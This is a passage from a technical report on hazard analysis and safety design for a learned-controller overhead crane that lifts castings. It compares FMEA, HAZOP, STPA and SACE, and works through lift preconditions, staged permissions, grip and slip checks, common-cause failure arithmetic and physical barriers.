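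FMEA also examines one cause at a time, as Sulaman and colleagues point out. A slightly worn gripper pad or a slightly abrupt stop may do no harm alone, but together they can make the robot drop a casting.

### HAZOP and its guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a system could depart from what its designers intended. The method comes from the chemical industry of the 1960s. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) describe four steps. The organisers define the scope and gather a team of experts. The team then divides the system into "nodes", each with its own function. Next, it combines guide words, such as "no", "more" and "part of", with attributes of each node to suggest deviations. Finally, it looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, and for ways to deal with it.

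The intention of "lift" on the example machine is to raise one casting to 2 m once the gripper has closed on it. A team might get this far in its first hour:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The hoist does not move | The crane sets off and drags the casting |
| More | The casting rises above 2 m | It hits the crane, or falls with more energy |
| Less | The casting stops at 0.3 m | It travels at the height of people's legs |
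| Early | The hoist starts before the gripper has closed | The casting topples or falls |
| Part of | Only one end leaves the floor | The casting slides out of the gripper |
| As well as | Something else comes up with the casting | The extra piece falls off on the way |
| Other than | The crane lifts something that is not a casting | The grip does not suit the object |

People might not think of the hazard in the "as well as" row without a prompt. A second casting would bring the total to 440 kg, and the load limit would stop the hoist. But a 40 kg lump of scrap stuck to the casting would bring the total to only 280 kg, so the hoist would lift it. The scrap could then fall off over the floor even with the gripper, ropes and sensor all working.

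Researchers disagree about whether learned software needs new guide words. Chambers proposes several, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and gives the example of a vehicle that mistakes a reflective floor for open space. Qi and colleagues apply HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the learned software, and the inside of the trained network. They tried this on an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock. At the development level, "less" can mean too little training data. A labelling mistake at this level is a "latent hazard", because it can do harm only later, through the vehicle.

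By contrast, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, were free to invent guide words for a driverless container carrier but found they needed none. The two positions can be reconciled. If a vehicle misreads a shiny floor and drives into something, a team would find that collision with an old guide word such as "no stop". The new words mostly help the team work out why the vehicle did not stop. On the example machine, "less training data" would lead a team to ask how many rusty castings the training pictures contained, a question that none of the rows above prompts.

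### STPA and its unsafe commands

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to report touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 m above the surface.

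Analysts can look for accidents of this kind with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. In the first, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the example machine, one loss is an injured person, and one hazard is a raised casting that the gripper does not hold securely.

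They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. Here a supervisor gives jobs to the learned controller. The controller commands the hoist, the gripper and the travel along the rails, and receives camera images, the gripper's jaw position and the load reading.

The third step takes each command and looks for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four ways for this to happen:

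| How a command can be unsafe | The command "lift" |
|---|---|
| Not giving it | The crane travels towards a bench with the casting still at 0.3 m |
| Giving it | The casting is still clamped to its stand, or someone is leaning over it |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The hoist starts while the jaws are still closing |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | The casting is still between the posts of its stand when the hoist stops, or the hoist runs on into double blocking |

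Each entry needs a situation as well as a command, because whether "lift" is safe depends on the situation. The analysts turn each entry into a constraint, such as "the hoist must not start while the jaws are moving".

In the last step, analysts work out why the controller might give the unsafe command, or why the machine might not carry out a safe one. Suppose a switch signals "closed" whenever the jaws meet firm resistance. In training, that signal nearly always came with a good grip, so the controller learned to lift when it appears. If the jaws then meet resistance from a thin rim, the switch signals correctly, the controller commands a lift as trained, and the hoist lifts on time, but the rim slips out of the jaws at a height of 1.5 m.

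#### A robot whose safety stop hides a fault

*An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) analysed a heavy-load arm and gripper on a wheeled base. The base drives itself between jobs, stands still while a worker guides the arm to pick up something heavy, and moves sideways with the worker during drilling. The study covered only the base's controller, so it did not address dropped loads.

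Its most useful finding is that a safety stop can hide a fault from the worker. If the base is in the wrong mode, has a faulty position signal and drifts too close to somebody, the safety stop halts it, as it should. But a halted base looks just like one standing still for a pick-up, so the worker cannot tell that anything is wrong until the stop is released. The researchers suggest adding a warning at the handles, where the worker stands, and locking the arm during a safety stop so that the worker can tell it from a pick-up, when the arm moves freely.

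The example machine could have a similar problem. A hoist that has stopped at the load limit looks much like one that has finished lifting. If the software confused the two, the machine might start to travel with a casting that is still snagged.

Adriaensen and colleagues described each situation by six features, such as whether the operator is close and whether the position signal is correct. These give 96 combinations for every command. For each command, the published table has four or five rows for giving it and as many for not giving it, and some rows cover several combinations. Even for one controller on one robot, analysts have to decide which combinations to examine.

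#### A warehouse robot that works as designed

Gianpiero Negri, who heads a robot safety group at Amazon Robotics, applied STPA to a robot that carries stock among warehouse workers at up to 2 m/s. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) lists nine unsafe control actions, such as not commanding a stop when a person is within braking distance.

Most of the nine selected causes involve wrong information about the surroundings rather than broken hardware. In one, the training data did not prepare the software for workers in yellow vests. In another, a gradual change in the lighting cuts the software's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. In a third, 50 robots share a system designed for 20. An engineer who tested each part separately would find nothing wrong, but the extra load raises the processing delay from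 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 m/s then travels 36 cm before it begins to react, instead of about 4 cm.

These scenarios come from an analysis, and Negri had not yet scheduled the field trials. The scenarios concern collisions rather than falling loads, but changes in lighting and clothing would affect a crane's cameras in much the same way.

### Which method finds more

The three methods overlap a good deal on the example machine. All of them can identify an overload, and both HAZOP and STPA identify a hoist that starts before the jaws have closed. They differ in which problems they bring up first. FMEA brings up the cracked gripper finger immediately, while an STPA team would reach it only late, as one of many reasons for an insecure load. The HAZOP team found the clinging scrap. STPA revealed the thin rim, which a HAZOP team could easily miss because the jaws closed, the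 switch signalled and the hoist started in the right order, with no departure from the design.

Published comparisons disagree about how large such differences are. According to Leveson and Thomas, in all the evaluations done so far, STPA found every accident scenario that the older methods found, along with many others, and cost much less. Leveson developed STPA, so they are hardly neutral. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favors STPA, but it compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, not with FMEA or HAZOP.

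Other researchers found smaller differences. Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. Heikkilä and colleagues had a team of two researchers apply HAZOP and a team of three apply STPA to the same driverless container carrier. The teams took a similar amount of time and found mostly similar scenarios, many involving commands that came late or in the wrong order. The one clear difference the researchers saw was that HAZOP is based on the assumption that the intended design is safe, whereas STPA can reveal a design that causes harm while working as intended. That is an important advantage for learned software, whose designers never wrote down exactly what it should do in each case.

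None of this gives a reliable count of the hazards each method finds. Both comparisons were qualitative, and Heikkilä's teams chose to judge the methods by the analysts' experience instead of the number of scenarios. Negri comes closest, judging that FMEA would hardly capture two of the nine unsafe control actions: an update based on a wrong estimate of the robot's position, and a confident but wrong classification of an unfamiliar scene. But the presentation does not include an FMEA of the same robot, so this is an expert's opinion about what one would miss.

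A count of hazards would be hard to interpret anyway. "The hoist lifts a casting that the gripper does not hold securely" is one hazard, or twelve if the analysts list each type of casting separately. It is more useful to know whether a method finds a serious hazard that the others miss, and STPA, FMEA and HAZOP each seem able to do that. SafeAI, a company that automates mining and construction vehicles, uses STPA for the system as a whole and FMEA for hardware such as sensors, as Brosque and Halder explain in *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment*. The same division would suit the example machine, with a HAZOP session added if the owner can spare the experts' time.

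### What the machine believes

All three methods can cover a wrong decision, but none was designed for a machine that makes many decisions for itself. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026) present a method for such machines in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They assume that engineers analyse the machine's conventional parts in the usual way, and they add an analysis of its decisions.

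The analysts break each task into steps. At some steps the machine needs information, which they write as a yes-or-no question, such as "is there an obstacle in the path?" At steps where the machine has to choose what to do, they list all the options. They then compare the real state of the world with the machine's "belief state" (what its software currently registers as true) and work out what each option would lead to.

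One decision on the example machine comes just after the jaws close. The question is whether the gripper holds the casting. Suppose the controller has four options: raise the casting to 2 m, raise it by 5 cm and wait, open the jaws and try again, or stop and call a worker. Two real states, two beliefs and four options make 16 combinations, of which these are the most interesting:

| Does the gripper hold the casting? | What the software registers | Option | Outcome |
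|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Raise to 2 m | Normal lift |
| Yes | No | Open and try again | Short delay |
| No | Yes | Raise to 2 m | The casting may fall from up to 2 m |
| No | Yes | Raise by 5 cm and wait | The casting may fall by up to 5 cm |
| No | No | Raise to 2 m | The casting may fall, although the software had the right information |
| No | No | Stop and call a worker | Someone comes close to an unstable casting |

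In the third row, the machine wrongly registers the casting as gripped. If the jaws missed completely, the gripper rises empty, the load sensor reads 40 kg instead of 240 kg, and the failed lift wastes only a little time. If the jaws caught the casting by its rim, though, the sensor reads 240 kg, the same as for a good grip. The casting leaves the floor and may slip at any height, hitting the ground with up to 3,900 J of energy.

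The yes-or-no question is too crude for this decision because "no" covers both an empty gripper, which is harmless and easy to detect, and a bad grip, which is dangerous but produces a normal load-sensor reading. The analysts should split "no" into these two states. The outcome also depends heavily on which option the machine chooses. After a 5 cm lift, a fall releases about 98 J, one-fortieth of the energy of a fall from 2 m, whatever the software registered.

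The effect of a mistake also depends on when it happens. A false "no" delays the lift by a few seconds if the casting is still on the floor, but at 2 m, opening the jaws to try again drops a casting that the gripper was holding securely. The analysts therefore have to repeat the exercise at every point in the lift where the controller can choose again.

Hawkins and colleagues describe each hazardous scenario by its task, the state of the environment and the decision. The third row would become "The crane is starting a lift, the gripper holds the casting only by its rim, and the crane raises the casting to 2 m." The method leaves out the false belief because it treats that as a possible cause of the scenario. This is sensible, because including the false belief would make better recognition software seem the obvious remedy. Without it, the scenario also covers the fifth row, where the software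 registers a bad grip and lifts anyway. This suggests a requirement for both rows that the crane must not raise a casting beyond a few centimetres until something has shown that the grip holds.

The drawback is that the tables get large. If the controller also has to know whether someone is nearby and whether the path is clear, there are eight possible real states and eight possible beliefs about them. With the same four options, that makes 256 combinations for a single decision.

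### A trial on a robotic glovebox

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes how a British team tried the method on a machine that handles objects. The team started with a real glovebox, a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. This one contained two robot arms, and the team imagined adding AI that would recognise samples and move them through cutting, cleaning and packing. The work also served as a test case for the nuclear regulator.

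The full range of tasks was too large to analyse, so the team kept four: moving the arm to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. At the time of writing, the team had finished the first two of SACE's eight stages, describing where and how the machine will operate and identifying its hazardous scenarios. It estimated that the project was about 40% complete, because the early stages take much of the effort.

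Even with four tasks, the analysis of decisions produced many possible outcomes. The team rated each outcome's severity to separate those that could hurt someone from those that were only inconvenient. In one scenario, the arm is carrying an object and continues along its path even though part of its own mounting frame is in the way. The impact could damage the frame and breach the sealed box, which led to the requirement that a moving arm must keep a safe distance from the frame. In another, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could spread contamination inside the box.

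Mulvana and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is that SACE gave them no way to check whether they had considered all the relevant environmental conditions. They relied on colleagues reviewing the work instead of a systematic test of completeness. A glovebox is also an unusually easy case, since the operators control its lighting, pressure and humidity. The example machine works in a building where sunlight moves across the floor, castings arrive rusty, and people walk in.

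The 2026 edition of SACE, which appeared after the trial, still offers only general advice on this point. It suggests an independent review by a qualified person or further analysis, such as simulation. Both can reveal missing scenarios, but a simulator contains only the conditions someone thought to include, and reviewers may share the analysts' blind spots. No method described here can prove that a list of hazards is complete. An owner can at least record which conditions the analysts considered and add new ones as the machine encounters them.

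Mulvana and colleagues also conclude from the trial that a team cannot apply SACE after it has built the system or settled its hardware, because the analysis shapes the design. Yet their own glovebox already existed, and they expect very few autonomous nuclear systems to be designed from scratch. An owner who adds learned software to an existing crane will be in the same position. The analysis can still show that the crane needs a new sensor or a lower carrying height, but making those changes will cost more than it would have at the design stage.

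The team expected the extra analysis to roughly double the time spent on safety in the short term. They also found that fixed, pre-programmed behaviour could easily replace the AI's decisions in a significant number of cases. This may be the easiest way to shorten the list. If a fixed program sets the example machine's route and carrying height, the learned software chooses only the grip, and its table for that decision shrinks from 256 combinations to 16.

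## Conditions verified before and during a lift

Even if a fixed program sets the route and the carrying height, the example machine can raise a casting that it holds only by the rim. A secure grip is therefore one of several conditions verified before the lift.

### From a lift plan to a list of checks

Crane lift planners already write down much of what a machine would have to check. ONR's list for planners includes the characteristics of the load, whether it sticks to its supports, how stable it is, how fast it will speed up and slow down, and how much clearance it needs. ONR also wants the crane to take up the weight gradually and then stop until somebody confirms that the weight is safe to lift.

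A plan for people can say "make sure the area is clear", because the reader knows roughly what counts as clear and will look again if a colleague walks in. A machine needs a measurement, a threshold, a time after which the reading expires, and a rule for when there is no reading. Here are some invented values for the example machine:

| Condition | What the machine measures | Threshold | How long the reading is valid | If the answer is unknown |
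|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight within rating | Load on the ropes | 230–250 kg (gripper and one casting) | Until the load changes by 10 kg | Do not raise the casting further |
| Grip secure | Jaw width, force on the pads, slip | Width within 5 mm of the expected value, 7,000 N on each pad, no slip in a 5 cm trial lift | Until the casting slips or hits something | Set the casting down |
| Load free of its support | Clamp switch, then the load on the ropes | Clamp open; load levels off below 250 kg | This lift only | Stop the hoist |
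| Path clear | Laser scan of the route | Nothing within 1 m of the load's path | 0.2 seconds | Do not travel |
| Nobody below | Gate lock and laser scan of the floor | Gate locked and floor empty | 0.2 seconds | Assume that someone is there |
| Landing place ready | Laser scan of the landing place | Flat, and empty for 10 cm around the casting | Until something enters it | Do not start the lift |

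The weight band is narrower than the crane's rating so that it also catches extra weight the crane could lift safely, such as a 40 kg lump of scrap stuck to a casting.

The 1 m margin allows for the 0.64 m a load can swing past an abrupt stop. Scans expire after 0.2 seconds because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.32 m in that time. In five seconds the same person could walk 8 m, so a scan that old would be useless.

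The last column matters because a broken check can look like a good result. A scanner may report no people because the floor is empty or because its lens is blocked. One solution is to put a fixed post at the edge of the area and require the scanner to detect it on every sweep. If the scanner doesn't detect the post, the result becomes "unknown" and the machine does not lift. This is harder to handle if the casting is already in the air, because the machine then has to find a safe way to stop.

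The robot cannot confirm a casting's weight or its grip on the casting while the casting is resting on its stand, because both can be checked only once the ropes start to pull. Permission to lift therefore has to come in stages.

### Permission in stages

Engineers often write such stages as a state machine, which lists the states a machine can be in and the conditions for moving from each to the next. The example machine needs six states:

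| State | What the machine may do | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Travel with the gripper empty and open | The gripper has stopped above a casting, and the ropes hold 40 kg |
| Grip | Close the jaws | Jaw width and pad force are right, the clamp is open, the path is clear, nobody is below and the landing place is ready |
| Trial lift | Raise the casting 5 cm and wait 2 seconds | The ropes hold a steady 230–250 kg, and the casting has risen with the gripper without slipping or tilting |
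| Carry | Raise the casting to 2 m and follow the route | The crane has stopped above the landing place, the load has stopped swinging, the landing place is still ready and nobody is below |
| Lower | Lower the casting | The ropes hold 50 kg or less, the gripper is at the right height and the casting is level |
| Release | Open the jaws and raise the gripper | The jaws are fully open, and the ropes hold 40 kg |

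While the machine carries or lowers a casting, the path must stay clear and the floor empty, and the casting must not slip. The condition after release guards against the mistake made at Nine Mile Point, where an operator moved the crane while the grapple still held its load.

The learned controller can request the next state, but a small fixed program decides whether to grant it, so the safety of the sequence does not depend on how often the controller makes a bad request. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains this with a robot that stacks toy blocks. The language model GPT-4 proposes plans, and a separate validator approves only those that follow the rules and reach the goal, so the robot never carries out a bad plan.

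*SAGE* (2026) describes a similar checker, which contains no language model. On 38 tasks, it blocked 206 actions proposed by four language models that violated a precondition, such as placing an object in a closed container. In a separate test, the checker made plans more valid but no better at achieving the intended goal. Similarly, the crane's permission logic could stop it from carrying a casting over a person but would not detect that it was delivering the wrong casting.

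### The rule for opening the gripper

The most important rule in the state machine is that the gripper cannot open until something else supports the casting. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different times, can express this precisely:

G (open → H₀.₅ supported)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "only if", and H₀.₅ means "throughout the last 0.5 seconds". "Supported" stands for the three conditions in the "Lower" row. The formula means that the jaws may open only if, throughout the last half second, the ropes have held 50 kg or less, the gripper has been at the right height for the landing place and the casting has been level.

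If one end of the casting lands on a rack, the jaws stay closed because the ropes still hold too much weight. Even if the ropes then go slack, the gripper is too high for the jaws to open. The half second is needed because a casting that bounces on landing can briefly take its weight off the ropes.

Monitoring software can check whether a robot meets its safety requirements while it is running. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that defines timing precisely, and their monitoring software detected faults they introduced on purpose. Tests on physical hardware revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. In another project, a monitor checked the distance between an overhead gantry robot and a person in a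 simulated warehouse.

The logic cannot correct a faulty sensor. If the load sensor sticks at 40 kg, only the height and tilt readings keep the jaws shut.

*LEASH* (2026) uses a learned model for the same job. Its "commit gate" scores the safety of operations such as opening a gripper or pouring just before they happen, because a release that looked safe when the robot began the movement may no longer be safe. Checking at that moment makes sense for the crane too, but a load sensor is much easier to test than a learned safety score.

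### How to tell whether the grip holds

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) examined where grasps fail when GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, controls robots directly. About three in five failures happened as the gripper closed, most often because it caught only a rim, tip or edge, or closed beside or above the object. About one in five happened after the robot picked up the object. In another 9.5%, the gripper was already empty, but the robot kept lifting or moving as if it still held something.

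The position of the jaws shows whether the gripper is empty, because they close further with nothing between them. *ProbeAct* (2026) adds a second test and confirms a grasp only if the object rises with the gripper. A casting held by the rim can pass both tests at first, but it will probably hang at an angle or start to slip within a couple of seconds. The trial lift therefore includes a pause and a check for tilt.

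*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) offers some evidence that checks after an action are useful. In its simulations, an AI model checked the conditions before each action, the effects after it, or both. The overall score was 41.5% with only the checks before, 53.0% with only the checks after, and 66.5% with both. Half of the simulated grasps failed, and these failures could be detected only after the grasp.

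#### Force

Sensors in the gripper's pads measure how hard the jaws squeeze, but not how slippery the casting is. With two pads, the most that friction can hold is

2 × μ × N

where N is the force on each pad and μ is the coefficient of friction. With 7,000 N on each pad and a μ of 0.3, friction can hold 4,200 N. That is just enough for an abrupt stop during lowering, which takes about 4,000 N. On an oily casting with a μ of 0.2, friction can hold only 2,800 N. The casting weighs about 2,000 N, so it would pass an ordinary trial lift and then fall at the first abrupt stop.

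One remedy is to do the trial lift with half the normal gripping force. Friction can then hold 2,100 N on the clean casting, which stays up, but only 1,400 N on the oily one, which slips from a height of 5 cm. If the casting stays up, the gripper returns to full force before carrying it. This works only if friction is proportional to the gripping force, which is not quite true of rubber pads, so the owner would have to test the method on the real gripper.

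#### Vacuum

In *CLAP*, Zou, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a pressure sensor costing a few dollars to the vacuum line of a robot arm that stacks blocks using a suction cup. The pressure shows whether the cup is sealed, leaking or open to the air. The software they compared it with received only the command to apply suction, so it carried on after a missed pick-up as though the arm were holding a block.

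With the sensor, the arm abandoned a movement after 0.13 seconds without a seal, whereas the other software could continue for up to 0.83 seconds before checking the scene again. The new system completed 97% of its tasks, compared with 70% for the AI model it was based on. Removing only the early stop reduced the success rate by 5 percentage points, or three trials out of 60, so much of the improvement came from other changes.

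Suction is not reliable enough for every load, even when the pressure reading is good. NRC's *Control of Heavy Loads at Nuclear Facilities* (2021) does not accept vacuum or electromagnetic devices as the principal means of holding a suspended load.

#### Slip

*FORTE* (2025) describes a slip detector built into soft robot fingers. In 310 trials it gave no false alarms and was right 93% of the time. Its published scores imply that it missed about one slip in six. In 20 trials with raw eggs and apples it missed three slips, all when the object rolled out of the side of the gripper. A casting held by its rim could turn in the same way.

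In *SlipSense*, Jian, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined pressure and vibration sensors and trained a network to check for slip 240 times a second. The network detected 76% of slips within 23 milliseconds. With unfamiliar objects, 1.6% of its readings were false alarms, or nearly four a second. At that rate, a crane that takes 20 seconds to carry a casting would get about 75 false alarms per lift, so it would have to wait for several positive readings in a row before reacting.

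In a more realistic trial, people pulled on unfamiliar objects in a robot hand 100 times. The system detected every slip without a false alarm, but five times the hand's corrective squeeze pushed a cable out of its grip. With no misses in 100 trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 3% (95% upper limit). Jian and colleagues have not measured how well the system detects slip while the robot is moving, when detection would matter most for a crane.

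Another test used a simple rule that reported slip only when both sensors indicated it. With unfamiliar objects, this reduced false alarms from about 20% of readings to 7%, but it also missed many real slips. A crane is safer if it stops when either sensor indicates slip, even though this causes more false alarms.

*An analysis of sensor selection for fruit picking with suction-based grippers* (2026) notes that, in earlier research, no single type of sensor reliably detected every kind of failed grasp. Force sensors measure how the weight shifts, vacuum sensors measure the seal, and proximity sensors detect the object moving away from the gripper.

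### One lift in a million

A check that works 99.9% of the time can still fail fairly often on a busy machine. Suppose that someone is below the load's path on 1 lift in 1,000, and that the check misses 1 in 1,000 of these cases. The machine then carries a casting over a person on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 lift in 1,000,000

With 50,000 lifts a year, that happens once in 20 years on average. The person is hurt only if the casting also falls or hits them.

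It is hard to show that the check is this good, because someone is below the path only about 50 times a year. To support the claim from normal operation alone, the owner would need 60 years to collect 3,000 such cases without a miss. The owner therefore has to stage the cases, with dummies or with volunteers under an empty crane. These tests should include people who are crouching, carrying things or partly hidden, because an upright person in the middle of an empty floor is the easiest to detect.

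If the check wrongly detects a person on 1% of the lifts where nobody is present, it will stop the machine unnecessarily about 500 times a year, compared with about 50 stops when someone is there. About ten out of eleven stops would be false alarms, which would give workers a strong motive to bypass the check.

#### When two checks fail together

Adding a second check that also misses 1 case in 1,000 would reduce the combined miss rate to 1 in a million, but only if the two checks are independent. The machine would then carry a casting over an undetected person once in 20,000 years.

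In practice, some causes defeat both checks at once. Dust can block two lenses, and a person crouching behind a pallet is out of sight of two scanners on the same wall. Let p be the chance that one check misses a person and β the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both miss is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Even a small β cancels most of the benefit:

| Share of misses with a shared cause (β) | Chance that both checks miss | Average time between such lifts |
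|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 years |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | 1,800 years |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | 200 years |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 years |

If the two checks share 10% of their misses, the second makes the machine ten times safer instead of a thousand times. A third check with the same weakness would add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. It would be more useful to identify that cause and choose a check it does not affect, such as a pressure-sensitive floor if the cause is dust.

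ONR warns that the parts holding up a load are vulnerable to common causes of failure even on cranes with two ropes. Two ropes of the same age from the same supplier will wear in much the same way.

### Checks that are themselves learned

A camera with trained software can detect people across a large floor and distinguish a person from a pallet, but its mistakes are systematic. If the software fails to recognise a kneeling worker in one image, it will probably fail again in the next, so taking ten pictures a second does not give it ten independent chances to detect that worker. If the worker kneels for five minutes, the check may fail for every lift during that time.

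A learned check can also judge whether a grip has worked, and researchers have tested such checks on a wider range of robot tasks. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) showed 13 AI systems recordings of 2,197 attempts at robot tasks and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. Each system's score was the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it judged correctly, so guessing would score 0.50. The best system scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success depends on close physical contact, none scored above 0.60. Whether a gripper holds a casting firmly or only by its rim also depends on contact.

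The systems tended to report "success" when the evidence was unclear. A lift check should instead treat unclear evidence as a failure.

Navasardyan and colleagues also combined the judgments of the three best systems by vote. This scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best system alone, at about three times the cost. All three systems had misjudged the same 134 attempts. Based on their individual scores, they would have shared only about 40 mistakes if their mistakes had been independent. One reason may be that all three judged contact from the same recordings, in which the important detail may occupy only a few dozen pixels.

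Newer models seem to do better. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's judgments of whether 400 robot actions had succeeded matched the human annotators' labels 79% of the time. Always answering "failed" would have scored 66%. The annotators then reviewed only the disagreements and accepted most of the model's answers, which raised the agreement to over 90%. Because they did not review the cases where the model had agreed with them, the review could only raise the figure.

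GPT-6 Astra both controlled the robots and judged their actions. Before each action it stated what it intended to do, and it later assessed the action against that intention. Without the stated intention, its accuracy fell to 25%, mostly because it answered that it could not tell. This method suits the study's purpose of finding which movements fail, but it would be weak protection for a crane, because if the controller intends to grip a casting at a bad point and does so, the action counts as a success.

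#### Why shared sensors add little

Suppose a loose bracket shifts the example machine's camera by 3 cm. The controller places the gripper 3 cm off target, and the jaws close on the rim. A second program that checks the grip with the same camera has the same error in its data and may well approve the grip. Here β is close to 100%, however good the second program is.

Using a different camera with the same trained network would catch the loose bracket, but probably not a rusty casting whose shape the network misjudges. Retraining the network on different data would help somewhat if the new data included rust. Neither problem affects the load sensor, the tilt sensor or the trial lift. A check on the learned controller is most useful when it measures something the controller did not use to make its decision.

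A check that uses a load sensor is easier to defend in a safety case than one that uses a second neural network. The owner can test the sensor with known weights and show how often it fails. To claim that two networks fail independently, the owner would need many examples of each one failing, and these are rare if the networks are reliable.

### Conditions suggested by language models

Whoever writes the list of conditions may leave one out. Language models contain a lot of information about everyday tasks and can suggest additions. Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, removed the action of starting the microwave from a simulated robot's instructions for heating soup. A conventional planner reported only that the task was impossible, while a language model identified the missing action. In another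 task, the planner left out closing the fridge after taking out a beer because the goal did not require it, and the model added that step. These are single demonstrations on household tasks, so they do not show how often a model would find a missing condition for a crane lift.

Models themselves also leave out necessary conditions. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) describes language models that translated cooking tasks into formal plans. Some plans failed at the first step because the model had not stated that the robot's hand was empty at the start. Others put pots and ingredients in the wrong places. The simulator rejected these plans, but a real crane would go ahead with the lift if a condition were missing.

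It therefore makes sense to use a language model when writing the list, not during the lift. The owner could ask it what else might be wrong with a casting that has passed all six checks. The model might suggest that the casting could still be hot enough to soften the gripper's rubber pads. An engineer would then have to decide whether that can happen, which sensor would detect it and what temperature is too high.

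Suggestions to add a condition are also less risky than suggestions to remove or relax one. An unnecessary condition that applies before the casting leaves its stand usually causes only some delay, but a condition that interrupts a lift halfway can leave 200 kg hanging in the air.

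## Barriers that work whatever the controller does

A casting can pass all six checks and still catch on a beam at a height of 1.5 m, or the hoist gearbox can break halfway through the lift. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on barriers that work independently of the learned controller.

### From the strongest barrier to the weakest

In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, the best design is one that removes the hazard altogether. Where that is impossible, ONR prefers passive measures, such as a wall, which need no power, signal or moving parts. Automatic equipment comes next, then equipment that somebody has to switch on, and finally procedures. For the example machine, this gives roughly the following order:

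| Barrier | On the example machine | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the lift | Roll the castings along a conveyor | Somebody lifts castings when the conveyor is out of order |
| Limit height or energy | Fit a long rigid spacer above the gripper, so that the hoist runs out of height with the casting 0.3 m up | Somebody takes the spacer out to clear an obstacle |
| Keep people out | Fence off the route | Somebody bypasses the gate |
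| Physical stops | Put buffers at the ends of the rails | The crane stops but the load swings on |
| Automatic trips | Stop the hoist when the load is too heavy | The sensor fails, the setting is wrong or the trip is too slow |
| Warnings and procedures | Sound a horn and forbid walking under loads | People stop noticing the horn |

With the spacer, the hoist can still pull the hook block into the crane and break the ropes, but the casting then falls only 0.3 m. Weaker barriers can still add protection alongside a strong one.

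Strong barriers are usually much cheaper to build in than to add. NRC's *Completion of Phase II of Control of Heavy Loads* (1985) estimates the cost of making a reactor's main crane "single-failure-proof", meaning that no single broken part in the lifting machinery would drop the load. The cost was about $250,000 at a future plant, $2 million at one awaiting its operating licence and $30 million at an operating one, mostly because the reactor would have to shut down for three months. NRC decided not to require the conversion. It would have cost about $1 million per unit of radiation dose avoided, a thousand times what NRC considered worthwhile.

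That calculation assumed that better training, procedures and inspection would already prevent about three-quarters of crane failures. The assumption looks optimistic, because the number of drops in NRC's later survey rose over time. Still, even a benefit a hundred times larger would not have justified the cost.

### Stopping an overload or a snag

An overload trip stops the hoist when a load sensor reads above a set limit. According to ONR, the limit is typically 105 to 110% of the rated load and should never exceed 125%. For the example machine, that means 315 to 330 kg, and never more than 375 kg. The trip should block every movement except lowering, so the machine can still put the load down.

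The margin above 100% leaves room for acceleration. Accelerating a 300 kg load upward at 0.5 m/s² puts the same force on the ropes as holding 315 kg at rest. The example machine normally lifts 240 kg, which at the same acceleration is equivalent to holding about 252 kg. Its owner can therefore keep the stricter 290 kg setting from the earlier goal structure without interrupting normal lifts.

Overload trips work well for loads that hang freely, but not when a load snags. *Enhanced Safety Crane Workshop*, a set of NASA training notes (Lytle, 2002), explains that a hoist motor can reach 180 to 275% of its rated torque in a fraction of a second, before an overload device can act. On the example machine, that would be a pull of 540 to 825 kg, and the momentum of the spinning motor would add to it.

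Suppose that the ropes stretch by 1 mm for every 500 N and that the hoist rises at 0.2 m/s. Once the casting catches on a beam, the pull grows by 100,000 N per second, equivalent to the weight of about 10,000 kg. It passes 330 kg in about 0.03 seconds. If the trip and the brake need 0.1 seconds, they act too late. At 0.02 m/s, the pull would grow by only about 100 kg in that time, so a slow start gives good protection when a casting is still clamped to its stand, but none against a snag halfway up at full speed.

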